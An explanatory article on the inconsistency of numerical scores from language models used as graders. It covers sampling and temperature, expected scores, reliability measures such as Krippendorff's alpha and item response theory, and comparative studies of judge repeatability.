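# Inconsistent Numerical Scores from Language Models Used as Graders

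## How a language model gives a text a score

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and produces words likely to come next. Because these models can follow written instructions, people also use them as graders. They show the model a translation, a summary, a school essay or another model's answer to a question, and ask for a number. Researchers call this practice LLM-as-a-judge, and call the grading model a judge. It caught on because human raters take time and money, and the older automatic metrics are crude. Those metrics, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words and word sequences that a text shares with a reference text. Somebody has to write a reference text for every test case, and a good text that uses different words can still score badly.

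A judge's score is less reliable than it looks. The same text may get a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next. Changing the labels on the scale or adding a model answer to the prompt can also shift the score. A judge that returns the same number every time may still give 9s to work that people consider average. These faults are easier to tell apart when looking at a single scoring request.

### One scoring request

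To have a model score a summary of a news article, for example, a script fills in a template and sends the result, called the prompt, to the model. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) used a fairly typical template in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. It opens by giving the model a role (the automatic summary evaluator of a writing editor), then names and defines one quality to rate, such as coherence. It sets a scale of whole numbers from 1 (very poor) to 10 (very good). The article and the summary follow.

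The item is the summary together with the task it answers. The source is the material from which someone made the rated text, which here is the article; for a translation, it is the original sentence. Some prompts also contain a reference, an example of a good answer, usually written by a person, for the judge to compare with the item. Others contain guidelines, which are instructions on what to reward and what to penalise. A rubric is a set of guidelines that describes each score on the scale. The rubric in *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025), for instance, runs from 0, for an answer unrelated to the reference, to 4, for one that matches it completely.

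Most of these parts are optional. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Source Language*, made four versions of one translation-scoring prompt by removing lines. The judge received the translation alone, with its source, with a reference, or with both. Qian, Sindhujan and colleagues (2024), in *What do Large Language Models Need for Machine Translation Evaluation?*, added lists of wrongly translated words or a summary of the human raters' guidelines. Because all these versions produce a number on the same 0–100 scale, it is easy to forget that the judge's task differs between them.

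The model replies in text, and a separate program has to extract the score. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, usually got a bare number, and when an explanation followed, they kept only the first number. Their version with one to five stars was harder to process, because two stars could be written as "2", "two", "two stars" or a pair of asterisks, and sometimes the answer was in Chinese. When a reply includes reasoning, the program can also mistake another digit for the score. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which concerns judges that read images as well as text, gives the examples "Step 2" and "5 charts". Its extraction program therefore takes the first digit from 1 to 5 after the marker "Score:". A manual check of 300 replies found no mistakes. A less careful program would add errors, and some replies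 contain no score.

### The score as a draw from a distribution

A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. For each position in the reply, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. The probabilities that a judge gives to each possible score, for one item under one prompt, make up the score distribution, and the reported score is one draw from that distribution.

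Suppose that on a 1–10 scale an item gets a 6 with probability 0.3, a 7 with probability 0.5 and an 8 with probability 0.2. Two runs of the same prompt on the same text agree only if both give a 6, both give a 7 or both give an 8. The chance of that is 0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04, or 38%. The two runs differ by one point half the time, and in the remaining 12% of cases one gives a 6 and the other an 8.

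How much of this variation a user sees depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks the next token. At temperature 1, the software draws from the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. At temperature T, the software replaces each probability p with p^(1/T), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, so the score in this example is 7 every time.

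| Temperature | Chance of a 6 | Chance of a 7 | Chance of an 8 | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 23.7% | 65.8% | 10.5% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Real systems do not always match the theory in the last row, but temperature still has a large effect in practice. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, compared runs at temperature 0.7 with runs at zero for 11 judges. Using 0.7 instead of zero accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation across repeated runs, depending on the judge.

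At temperature zero, the example item gets a 7, even though a 6 was more likely than an 8. The expected score keeps that information because it averages the possible scores, weighting each by its probability: 6 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.2 = 6.9. A second item with the probabilities of 6 and 8 swapped would also get a 7 at temperature zero, but its expected score would be 7.1. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that reporting only the most likely score maps differently shaped distributions to the same number. Using the expected score instead is a common remedy for inconsistent scores.

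There are two ways to get the distribution. The first is to read the token probabilities directly, if the model's provider reveals them. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) describes the usual method, which keeps only the probabilities of valid score tokens and rescales them to sum to 1. If "6", "7" and "8" had probabilities of 0.27, 0.45 and 0.18, and the other 0.10 lay on tokens that are not scores, dividing by 0.9 would give the 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in the example. This can be harder when a model attaches a space to the digit, which makes it a different token, or when the provider returns only part of the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any missing score.

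If a provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the user can run the prompt many times at temperature 1 and average the scores. Stureborg and colleagues did this with ten runs per item. The average approaches the expected score as the number of runs increases, but with ten runs it is still an estimate.

A score distribution gives the probability of each token after one particular prompt. It is not strictly a measure of the judge's doubt about the text, although *TrustJudge* describes it as the model's internal assessment. Changing the scale or adding a reference changes the prompt, which may produce a different distribution and a different expected score. A score can therefore change because it is drawn again from the same distribution or because the distribution itself has changed. Averaging more runs reduces only the variation from repeated draws.

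### When reasoning comes before the score

The description so far assumes that the reply begins with the score. The template of Stureborg and colleagues puts the score before the rationale. A model produces tokens in order, and each depends on those before it, so the rationale cannot affect the score. Many other prompts have the judge reason in writing before it scores, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. Qian and colleagues did this in two steps. They requested a step-by-step analysis of how a translation differed from the reference, then included that analysis in a second request for a score.

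The score now depends on which reasoning the model writes. Suppose that 30% of the paragraphs a judge might write about the example item lead to a firm 6, 50% to a firm 7 and 20% to a firm 8. Over many complete runs, the scores have the same spread as before. But after any one paragraph, nearly all the probability is on a single score, so a program that computes the expected score from the token probabilities gets about 6, 7 or 8 instead of the overall average of 6.9. Temperature zero no longer guarantees a 7 either, because the paragraph built from the most likely token at each step may be one that leads to a 6. To estimate the 6.9, one has to generate the whole reply many times, including the reasoning, and average the scores.

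Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the narrowing. They had GPT-4o rate answers from 1 to 9, with and without writing a brief explanation first, and computed the spread (standard deviation) of the score distribution. On a set of answer pairs called RewardBench, the spread averaged about 0.8 points without the explanation and 0.3 with it (0.103 and 0.039 of the scale's length). They interpret this as the model committing to one line of reasoning and losing its initial uncertainty. They generated only one explanation per item, at temperature zero, and so did not measure how much the score would vary from one explanation to another. The smaller spread is therefore not evidence that the model grades more consistently when it explains first.

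Evidence from outside grading suggests that this hidden variation can be large. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a set of tests that runs reasoning models repeatedly on the same tasks, starts from the observation that one setup can follow different reasoning paths to different answers. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the influence of the reasoning text from the model's own leanings on tasks where human annotators disagree. The text accounted for 99% of the variance in whether the model's top answer was right, while the model's leanings mostly determined how it ranked the options. If judges work the same way, the written reasoning largely determines which score is their top choice.

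### Where the practice came from

Later grading prompts followed the pattern of two from 2023, both of which borrowed their scales from human raters. The first is GEMBA (GPT Estimation Metric Based Assessment), which Kocmi and Federmann designed for translation. Its best-known version has the judge score a translation, with or without a reference translation, on "a continuous scale from 0 to 100", where zero means "no meaning preserved" and one hundred means "perfect meaning and grammar".

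That scale came out of a long debate at WMT, the annual machine translation conference, about how people should rate translations. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) recounts that the early campaigns collected 5-point ratings of adequacy (how much of the meaning the translation keeps) and fluency. WMT then switched to ranking systems against each other. In 2013 Graham and colleagues argued that raters were more consistent on a 100-point continuous scale than on a 5-point one, and by 2017 WMT had adopted such a scale, called Direct Assessment, as its official method. In 2022 the organisers added seven labelled tick marks. These helped to stabilise scores across raters, according to a dataset description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Kocmi and Federmann based their main prompts on this 2022 version.

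GEMBA scores each segment of text separately (item level), then averages the scores to rate a whole translation system (system level). With GPT-4 as the judge and a reference translation in the prompt, GEMBA put pairs of systems in the same order as professional annotators 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier metric. At item level, however, it was slightly behind the best existing metrics.

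The second prompt, G-Eval, comes from *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) and is best known for rating summaries from 1 to 5. It rates them on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, the four qualities used in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), where experts and crowd workers rated the output of 16 summarisation systems on 100 news articles. Parts of the G-Eval prompt are worded as if for a human rater, such as the request to "keep this document open while reviewing". The model also writes a list of evaluation steps, which is added to the prompt. Liu and colleagues call this list a chain of thought, but it does not discuss the particular summary, and the prompt ends with a form for scores only.

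G-Eval also made the expected score popular. Liu and colleagues used it because their judges usually returned whole numbers, even when the prompt explicitly asked for decimals. For one summary in the paper, the expected score is 2.59, a value that no single reply would have contained. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so the paper estimates them from 20 runs at temperature 1.

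Researchers still use both prompts. *When LLMs Struggle* (2025) reproduces the GEMBA prompt without the reference translation for work on languages with little training data. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* follows G-Eval closely, including the 20 runs at temperature 1.

### Current uses

Language model judges now grade much more than translations and summaries. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that start to behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples. GPT-4o rates each of these models' answers from 0 to 100, once for how well the answer respects human values and safety and once for coherence. The final figure is the expected score. For example, if GPT-4o assigns a probability of 60% to "30" and 40% to "40", the answer gets 34.

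*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) has judges rate candidate solutions to research-level math problems from 1 to 10. To check whether the prompt's wording affected its rankings, it called two of the judges 64 times each per solution and averaged the scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of how well AI agents plan experiments, uses a coarser scale of 0, 1 and 2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 both score the agents' written reasoning, and the published score is the mean of the two. Even so, the paper treats the score of any single piece of reasoning as noisy and expects a more stable signal only from averages over several pieces.

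## Repeatability, accuracy and calibration as separate properties

People who call a judge reliable may mean that it is repeatable, accurate or calibrated. Repeatability is how consistent its scores are when someone reruns the identical prompt with the same model and settings. Accuracy is how closely its ranking of items matches the ranking from human ratings. Calibration is how closely a given score corresponds to the same level of quality on the human scale. If a judge is well calibrated, people would also give an 8 to the texts it scores 8.

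A judge can have one of these properties and lack the others. The table below gives human ratings of four essays on a 1–10 scale, and the scores of three imaginary judges.

| Essay | Human rating | Constant judge | Generous judge | Noisy judge, run 1 | Noisy judge, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

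The constant judge always gives a 7, so it is perfectly repeatable but useless. The generous judge adds two points to every human rating. It puts the essays in the right order, so it can pick the best one, but with a pass mark of 6 it passes essay B, which people rated 4. The noisy judge's two scores for each essay average to the human rating, but it makes mistakes on any single run. Run 1 puts B above C, and run 2 puts B last. Subtracting two points would correct the generous judge and averaging many runs would correct the noisy one, but neither would help the constant judge.

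Real judges also combine these faults in different ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* had 12 judges score practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam from 0 to 1000. All 12 were about equally accurate, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores, but the harshest and the most generous were 219 points apart. Repeating each request made the scores steadier but did not bring them up to human accuracy. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2025) tested older models and compared them with GPT-4's scores instead of human ratings. On factuality, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Instruct matched GPT-4 almost equally well (correlations of 0.54 and 0.56), but GPT-3.5's scores were less consistent over five runs.

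### Measuring repeatability

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that get the same score twice. It can mislead badly when one score is much more common than the rest. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two labels, one of which covers 95% of items. If two raters assign labels independently at those rates, both pick the common label 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and the rare one 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so they agree on 90.5% of items by chance.

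Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement of this kind. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between scores for the same item with the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to items at random. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two people label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six, which gives an alpha of only 0.095.

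For numerical scores, the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference. The calculation for the noisy judge starts with its two runs:

| Essay | Run 1 | Run 2 | Difference | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 9 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 28, so the observed disagreement is 28 / 4 = 7. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference across all 28 possible pairs of the eight pooled scores (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 9), which is 432 / 28, or about 15.43. Alpha is therefore 1 − 7 / 15.43, or about 0.55. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good agreement and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8, so this judge is below both thresholds.

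Alpha depends on how one measures disagreement. If a one-point mismatch counts as much as an eight-point one, the noisy judge disagrees with itself on all four essays and its alpha is −0.04. For one set of ratings by four people, Krippendorff calculates an alpha of 0.743 if all mismatches count equally, 0.815 if the scores count as ranks and 0.849 with squared differences. Two published alphas are comparable only if they use the same measure. Haldar and Hockenmaier, for instance, treat 1–5 ratings as ranks, but the original agreement figures for SummEval, the benchmark they use, were based on squared differences.

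Alpha also depends on how much the items differ. If a judge scores 100 texts twice and gives a 7 every time except for a single 8, its two scores match on 99 of the texts, but its alpha is exactly 0. This is because the single 8 would cause just as much disagreement if the 200 scores were paired at random. For the constant judge, alpha is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Alpha thus tests whether differences between items stand out from differences between runs, so the same amount of noise gives a lower alpha on a batch of similar essays than on a mixed batch.

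Another common measure for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from differences between items rather than between runs. With two runs and many items, it is almost the same as alpha with squared differences.

The choice between raw agreement and alpha also matters when comparing different raters. On MT-bench, a benchmark where raters pick the better of two chatbot conversations or call a tie, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that people matched the majority human vote 82.7% of the time, but alpha between the human raters was only 0.478.

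### Measuring accuracy and calibration

The usual measure of accuracy is a correlation with human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation uses the scores themselves, while a rank correlation uses only their order. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of item pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The noisy judge's first run orders five of the six essay pairs correctly, so its Kendall correlation is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of scores.

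All of these give the generous judge a perfect 1, since adding two points to every score changes neither the order nor the spacing. Measuring calibration requires comparing the actual numbers. A first step is to take the average difference between a judge's scores and the human ratings. Researchers who study raters call a consistent difference of this kind severity or leniency. But the average difference can't distinguish the generous judge from the constant judge in the first table, since it is +2 for both. Errors can also cancel in the average, as when a judge scores weak essays too high and strong ones too low.

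A more informative check is to average the human ratings of all the items that received a given score. For the generous judge, the items scored 8 have a human average of 6, and every other score is also two points too high. But a judge that always answered 5 would pass this check, because the four essays' human ratings average 5. Noise can also make a judge look poorly calibrated. An item that gets a 9 on a single run probably scored above its own average on that run, so the human average for such items tends to be below 9 even if the judge is right on average about each of them. Averaging several runs first reduces this problem.

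Accuracy can differ between single texts (item level) and averages over a system's texts (system level), because random errors largely cancel in an average. Suppose that a judge's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that every text from one translation system is half a point better than its counterpart from another. The judge scores the better system higher 57% of the time when comparing one text from each, and 96% of the time when comparing averages over 100 texts from each. Errors that consistently favour one system, such as extra points for its style, do not cancel, however many texts are averaged. A result at one level may therefore not hold at the other, as GEMBA's mixed results against earlier metrics illustrate.

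### How noise limits the correlation with people

Random error in either set of scores lowers the correlation between them. To work out by how much, treat each score as a true value plus an error. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of its variance that comes from the true values. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they do not affect the covariance, which measures how far the two sets of scores move together. They do widen the spread of each set: at a reliability of R, the standard deviation is 1/√R times that of the true values. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

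observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge's reliability × human reliability)

If the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the square root of their product is about 0.65, so the observed correlation would be about that even if the judge's true scores matched the human ones perfectly. An observed correlation of 0.5 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.77.

A low correlation may therefore be due as much to unreliable human ratings as to the judge. In SummEval, expert raters scored the summaries in two rounds, and their agreement, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, rose from 0.413 to 0.713. If we treat those figures as rough reliabilities, a judge with a reliability of 0.6 could correlate at most 0.50 with the first-round ratings and 0.65 with the second.

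The formula can also show that noise is not the whole explanation. In the essay audit, two runs per essay were enough to bring the judges' reliability to about 0.8. For noise alone to limit the best judge's correlation to 0.56, the human scores' reliability would have to be below 0.4. That is possible, but nobody can check, because the Brazilian essay collection has only one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave them.

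The calculation has two weak points. A judge that makes the same mistake every time counts as reliable, so its consistency raises the cap without making its scores more accurate. If the judge and the human raters share an error, such as overrating long texts, their observed correlation can exceed the cap.

### Separating a text's quality from a judge's use of the scale

Alpha and correlation use the raw scores. A text might get a 4 because it is good or because the judge gives 4s freely. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, tries to separate these two explanations. In an exam, it estimates each student's ability together with the difficulty of each question. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) apply it to language model judges in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, with the quality of a text in place of the student's ability and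 each version of a grading prompt in place of a question.

Their model treats a rating as the text's quality plus random noise. A row of thresholds then divides the result into scores, so that anything between the threshold for a 4 and the threshold for a 5 becomes a 4. The probability of a score of at least k is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(q − b)))

where q is the quality of the text, b is the threshold for score k, and a is the discrimination, which is high when there is little noise. Take a text with a quality of 0.5 and a prompt with a discrimination of 2. If the threshold for a 4 is at 0, the text gets at least a 4 with a probability of 73%. If another version of the prompt has that threshold at 1, the same text gets at least a 4 only 27% of the time.

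Choi and colleagues gave seven judges four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The judges, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and models from the Qwen3 and Llama 4 families, ran at temperature zero. They rated summaries, dialogue replies, chatbot answers and generated or edited images. The study measured how stable scores are under trivial changes to the prompt, rather than how repeatable they are when the prompt is identical.

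The paper measures steadiness in two ways. For prompt consistency, it calculates how widely estimated quality varies among items with the same score, then the relative variation of that figure across the four prompts. It accepts values up to 0.10. Marginal reliability is the share of variance in the quality estimates that reflects differences between items rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and the paper requires at least 0.7. No judge met both standards on every quality it rated.

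The two measures often conflicted. The image judges had a marginal reliability of 0.80 to 0.96, but their prompt consistency ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, far above the limit. Their estimates separated the images well, but changing a few words in the prompt could alter how they used the scale. All seven judges had a marginal reliability between 0.34 and 0.53 for the understandability of dialogue replies, which they rated only 0 or 1.

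Choi and colleagues then tested changes to the dialogue prompt. More detailed instructions generally made the ratings less sensitive to wording, but hardly improved marginal reliability. For naturalness, moving from a 3-point to a 5-point scale raised marginal reliability from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95, and moving to 7 points brought no consistent further gain. The paper also reports that asking for reasoning before the score gave more stable results, but its figures are mixed. GPT-4o's ratings became much more stable on naturalness, whereas GPT-4o-mini's became less stable on all five qualities than with the detailed instructions alone.

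As human scores rose, the judges' quality estimates also rose for the coherence of summaries, but levelled off or fell for the perceptual quality of some edited images. Correlations with human scores were 0.2 to 0.5 for the text tasks and near zero for the image tasks. Choi and colleagues take the near-zero correlations as a sign that the image judges may be rating something other than what people rate.

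They also compare the overall distribution of a judge's quality estimates with the human one, and suggest that a large distance can reveal a judge that is too lenient or too strict. The method is poorly suited to that because it places each judge's estimates on a separate scale centred on 0. A judge that added two points to every rating would have lower thresholds but the same quality estimates. Comparing whole distributions also ignores which text got which estimate.

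Detecting leniency requires a common scale for all raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* builds one with a many-facet Rasch model, which is related to the model above and gives each rater a severity term. The odds of getting one score instead of the score below it depend on the text's quality minus the rater's severity minus a threshold. The paper uses the pooled human score as the zero point for severity. In a Rasch model, the common scale depends on the strong assumption that all raters separate good texts from bad ones equally sharply.

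Other recent work with Rasch models finds that a model judge can differ from people in more than severity. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports systematic differences between model and human raters on a scale anchored to human ratings, and warns that a rating form that works for people may not work for models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) reports that judges and people can agree on the quality of summaries but disagree on which summaries are hard to judge. It identifies hard summaries by how much their ratings differ from what the Rasch model predicts from quality, severity and thresholds.

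### How repeatable are human raters?

Human ratings are the standard for both accuracy and calibration, but researchers seldom ask people to rate the same text twice. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that existing benchmarks contain no data on how well human raters agree with themselves, although such checks are standard in essay grading, physical therapy and clinical diagnostics. Data on agreement between different raters is more common, but Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a survey in which only 18% of 135 papers on text generation analysed it.

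The fair comparison for a judge's repeatability is one person rating the same texts on two occasions, ideally far enough apart to forget the first scores. The lack of such data makes it easy to use agreement between different people instead. On SummEval, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that judges agreed with themselves more than people agreed with each other. Alpha between the experts ranged from 0.398 for relevance to 0.798 for consistency. But two people can disagree because one is stricter or cares more about style, and neither reason applies when one judge scores the same text twice. Agreement between two experts is better compared with agreement between two different models.

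## Different scores for an identical prompt

In 2024, Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4, then a leading judge model, score the SummEval summaries repeatedly. Agreement between its own scores was lower (alpha = 0.587) than agreement between human experts (0.659).

Studies of judges newer than GPT-4 have found consistency ranging from poor to nearly perfect. Much of that range comes from differences in how the studies ran their judges.

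### Reruns with sampling switched on

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three judges that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, and a Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each judge rated every item three times, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. They also tried up to ten runs, which made no significant difference to alpha. This is expected because alpha describes the typical disagreement between two runs, and extra runs only make the estimate more precise.

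Two of their three datasets ask for a label instead of a score. SummaC combines six older collections of machine-written summaries, and the judge labels each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. In one example, the article follows a white humpback whale up Australia's east coast, while the summary reports a capture off the Western Isles. MT-Bench, in which judges compare two chatbots' conversations, consists of 80 two-part questions on topics such as reasoning and maths. Alpha across the three runs was as follows:

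| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

If a judge used SummaC's two labels equally often, an alpha of 0.33 would mean that two runs give the same label 66% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. An alpha of 0.79 would mean that they give the same label 89% of the time. On MT-Bench, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the examples.

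The third dataset, SummEval, does use scores, from 1 to 5 for each of four qualities. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had high alphas for coherence and consistency, but all three judges had low alphas for fluency. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that a judge's reliability depends heavily on which quality it rates. Part of the difference may come from alpha itself, since if nearly all the summaries are grammatical, a little noise is enough to make alpha low.

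Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, using 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, a dataset that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. Twelve judges scored each answer at temperature 0.7, ten times on a 1–5 scale and ten times on a 1–10 scale. The steadiest judges, including Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, gave an answer its most common score in 70% to 80% of runs. Prometheus-v2 7B and Llama 8B did so in only 40% to 50%. The item described earlier, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% for a 6, a 7 and an 8, would get its most common score 57% of the time at temperature 0.7. Selene and Prometheus were both trained specifically as judges, so such training does not guarantee steady scores.

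Measuring agreement with the most common score makes a grader look more consistent than comparing two runs would. If 75% of runs give an item its most common score, two runs agree only 56% to 63% of the time, depending on whether the remaining runs scatter or all give the same alternative. Most scores in this test were also near the top of the scale, where a one-point change can matter more than it seems to.

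*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) tested five judges on real questions and answers from a company's chatbot. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Each judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0. Completeness scores were the least consistent.

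Lau's results also show that a low average spread can hide large variation on a few items. At temperature 1, Gemini gave most answers the same accuracy score on nearly every run, but on a few questions its score jumped between 0 and 1. The prompt may have contributed, because it tells the judge to give zero on everything if the answer amounts to "I don't know", so one yes-or-no decision can move a score across the entire scale.

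*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used the most repetitions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each scored two answers to each of 29 tasks from 1 to 10, repeating this 50 times per answer at temperature 1. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation that comes from differences between items, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Scores for the same answer typically had a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

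Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, and their average scores were 9.3 and 9.4. Because the answers hardly differed, modest noise made up a large share of the variation. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, as they might in a mixed batch of student essays, the same noise would give an intraclass correlation of 2² / (2² + 0.6²), or about 0.92. A single 8 and a single 9 are therefore weak evidence that one good answer is better than another, but the same judge could still separate good work from bad quite reliably.

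### Studies that found steadier judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found much greater consistency. They ran 16 judges three to five times each at temperature zero on the task of picking the better of two answers, with caching disabled so that the software could not return a stored reply. Average test–retest reliability (how well a judge agrees with itself) was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder items on which one answer is objectively correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, had values of 0.977 and 0.978 respectively.

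These figures are hard to reconcile with the alphas of 0.27 to 0.56 that Haldar and Hockenmaier found on the same benchmark. The task and the available verdicts were essentially the same, so neither can explain a gap this large. The measure could explain some of it. Norman and colleagues define test–retest reliability as agreement but also write it as an alpha, so it is unclear whether their figure corrects for chance. Even so, Qwen3's raw agreement in the earlier study was far below 0.94. It gave three identical verdicts in 61.3% of cases, so two runs agreed at most about 74% of the time, the rate if every other case split two against one.

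The remaining differences are the models, the temperature and the use of reasoning. Norman and colleagues used temperature zero and switched off the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Haldar and Hockenmaier sampled at temperature 0.6, and two of their three judges were reasoning models. Each difference is a plausible explanation, but no experiment has changed them one at a time on the same MT-Bench items.

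Even within a single study, consistency depends on the task, scale and measure. The judges tested by Haldar and Hockenmaier were all less consistent on MT-Bench than on SummaC, and those tested by Norman and colleagues were on average less consistent on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. A finer scale also makes a judge less likely to repeat its earlier score. If a judge's underlying rating of a text varies by a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs, and the judge rounds it to a whole number, two runs give the same score about 42% of the time. With steps twice as wide, they would do so about 66% of the time. An exact-match figure for a 1–10 scale is therefore not comparable with one for a 1–5 scale or for a choice between two answers.

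Some studies report steady scores because they look only at averages. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5 in a test of safety over several turns of conversation, then scored the same replies three more times as a check. The average scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and three open models had standard deviations of only 0.003 to 0.066 points across the repeats. This is good evidence that the averages are steady, but little evidence that the scores of individual replies are. If each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, an average over 1,000 replies would have a standard deviation of 0.6 / √1000, or about 0.02.

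### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the best understood cause, and lowering the temperature only partly removes its effect. For the item with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, two runs agree 38% of the time at temperature 1 and 45% of the time at 0.6, the temperature Haldar and Hockenmaier used.

When a judge reasons before it scores, variation in the reasoning can also change the score. This can happen even at temperature zero if something slightly disturbs the model's probabilities. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of differing on a second run. A one-token score with no explanation would then change 0.1% of the time. A 300-token explanation would have a 26% chance of at least one change, although many of these changes would not affect the score.

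In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 difficult coding and maths prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard. Every run used temperature zero and the same dated version of GPT-4.1. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and Yorke combined the verdicts into a win, a loss or a tie for each prompt. A rerun changed this outcome for 17.7% to 21.2% of prompts when the judge reasoned first, depending on the instructions, and for 2.0% to 7.0% when it returned only a verdict.

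Reasoning may not be the only cause of that gap. Yorke points out that the verdict-only version of the standard prompt also drops other instructions, such as telling the judge to write its own answer first and to look for errors. Another pair of prompts, which put accuracy first and never asked for the judge's own answer, gives a somewhat cleaner comparison. The gap there was just as wide, with 19.3% of outcomes changing with reasoning and 2.0% without. Verdict-only judging also produced many more ties (43.5% against 18.5% under the standard criteria), so it may be steadier partly because the judge expresses fewer slight preferences.

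If the software always picks the most likely token, scores can differ between runs only if the token probabilities differ. Rounding is one possible cause. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step of a sum, so the order of the steps can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101.

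A language model computes its probabilities from an enormous number of such sums, using numbers with more digits. Providers process several customers' requests together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently. Batch size can affect how the chips divide and order the sums, so the same prompt can get very slightly different probabilities depending on what else the server is doing.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, names two more possible causes. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, and other requests in the batch can affect which ones are used. Providers also spread requests over different machines, which may not do the arithmetic in exactly the same way. Ayyagari treats all of these as hypotheses, since the experiments measured only how much the results varied.

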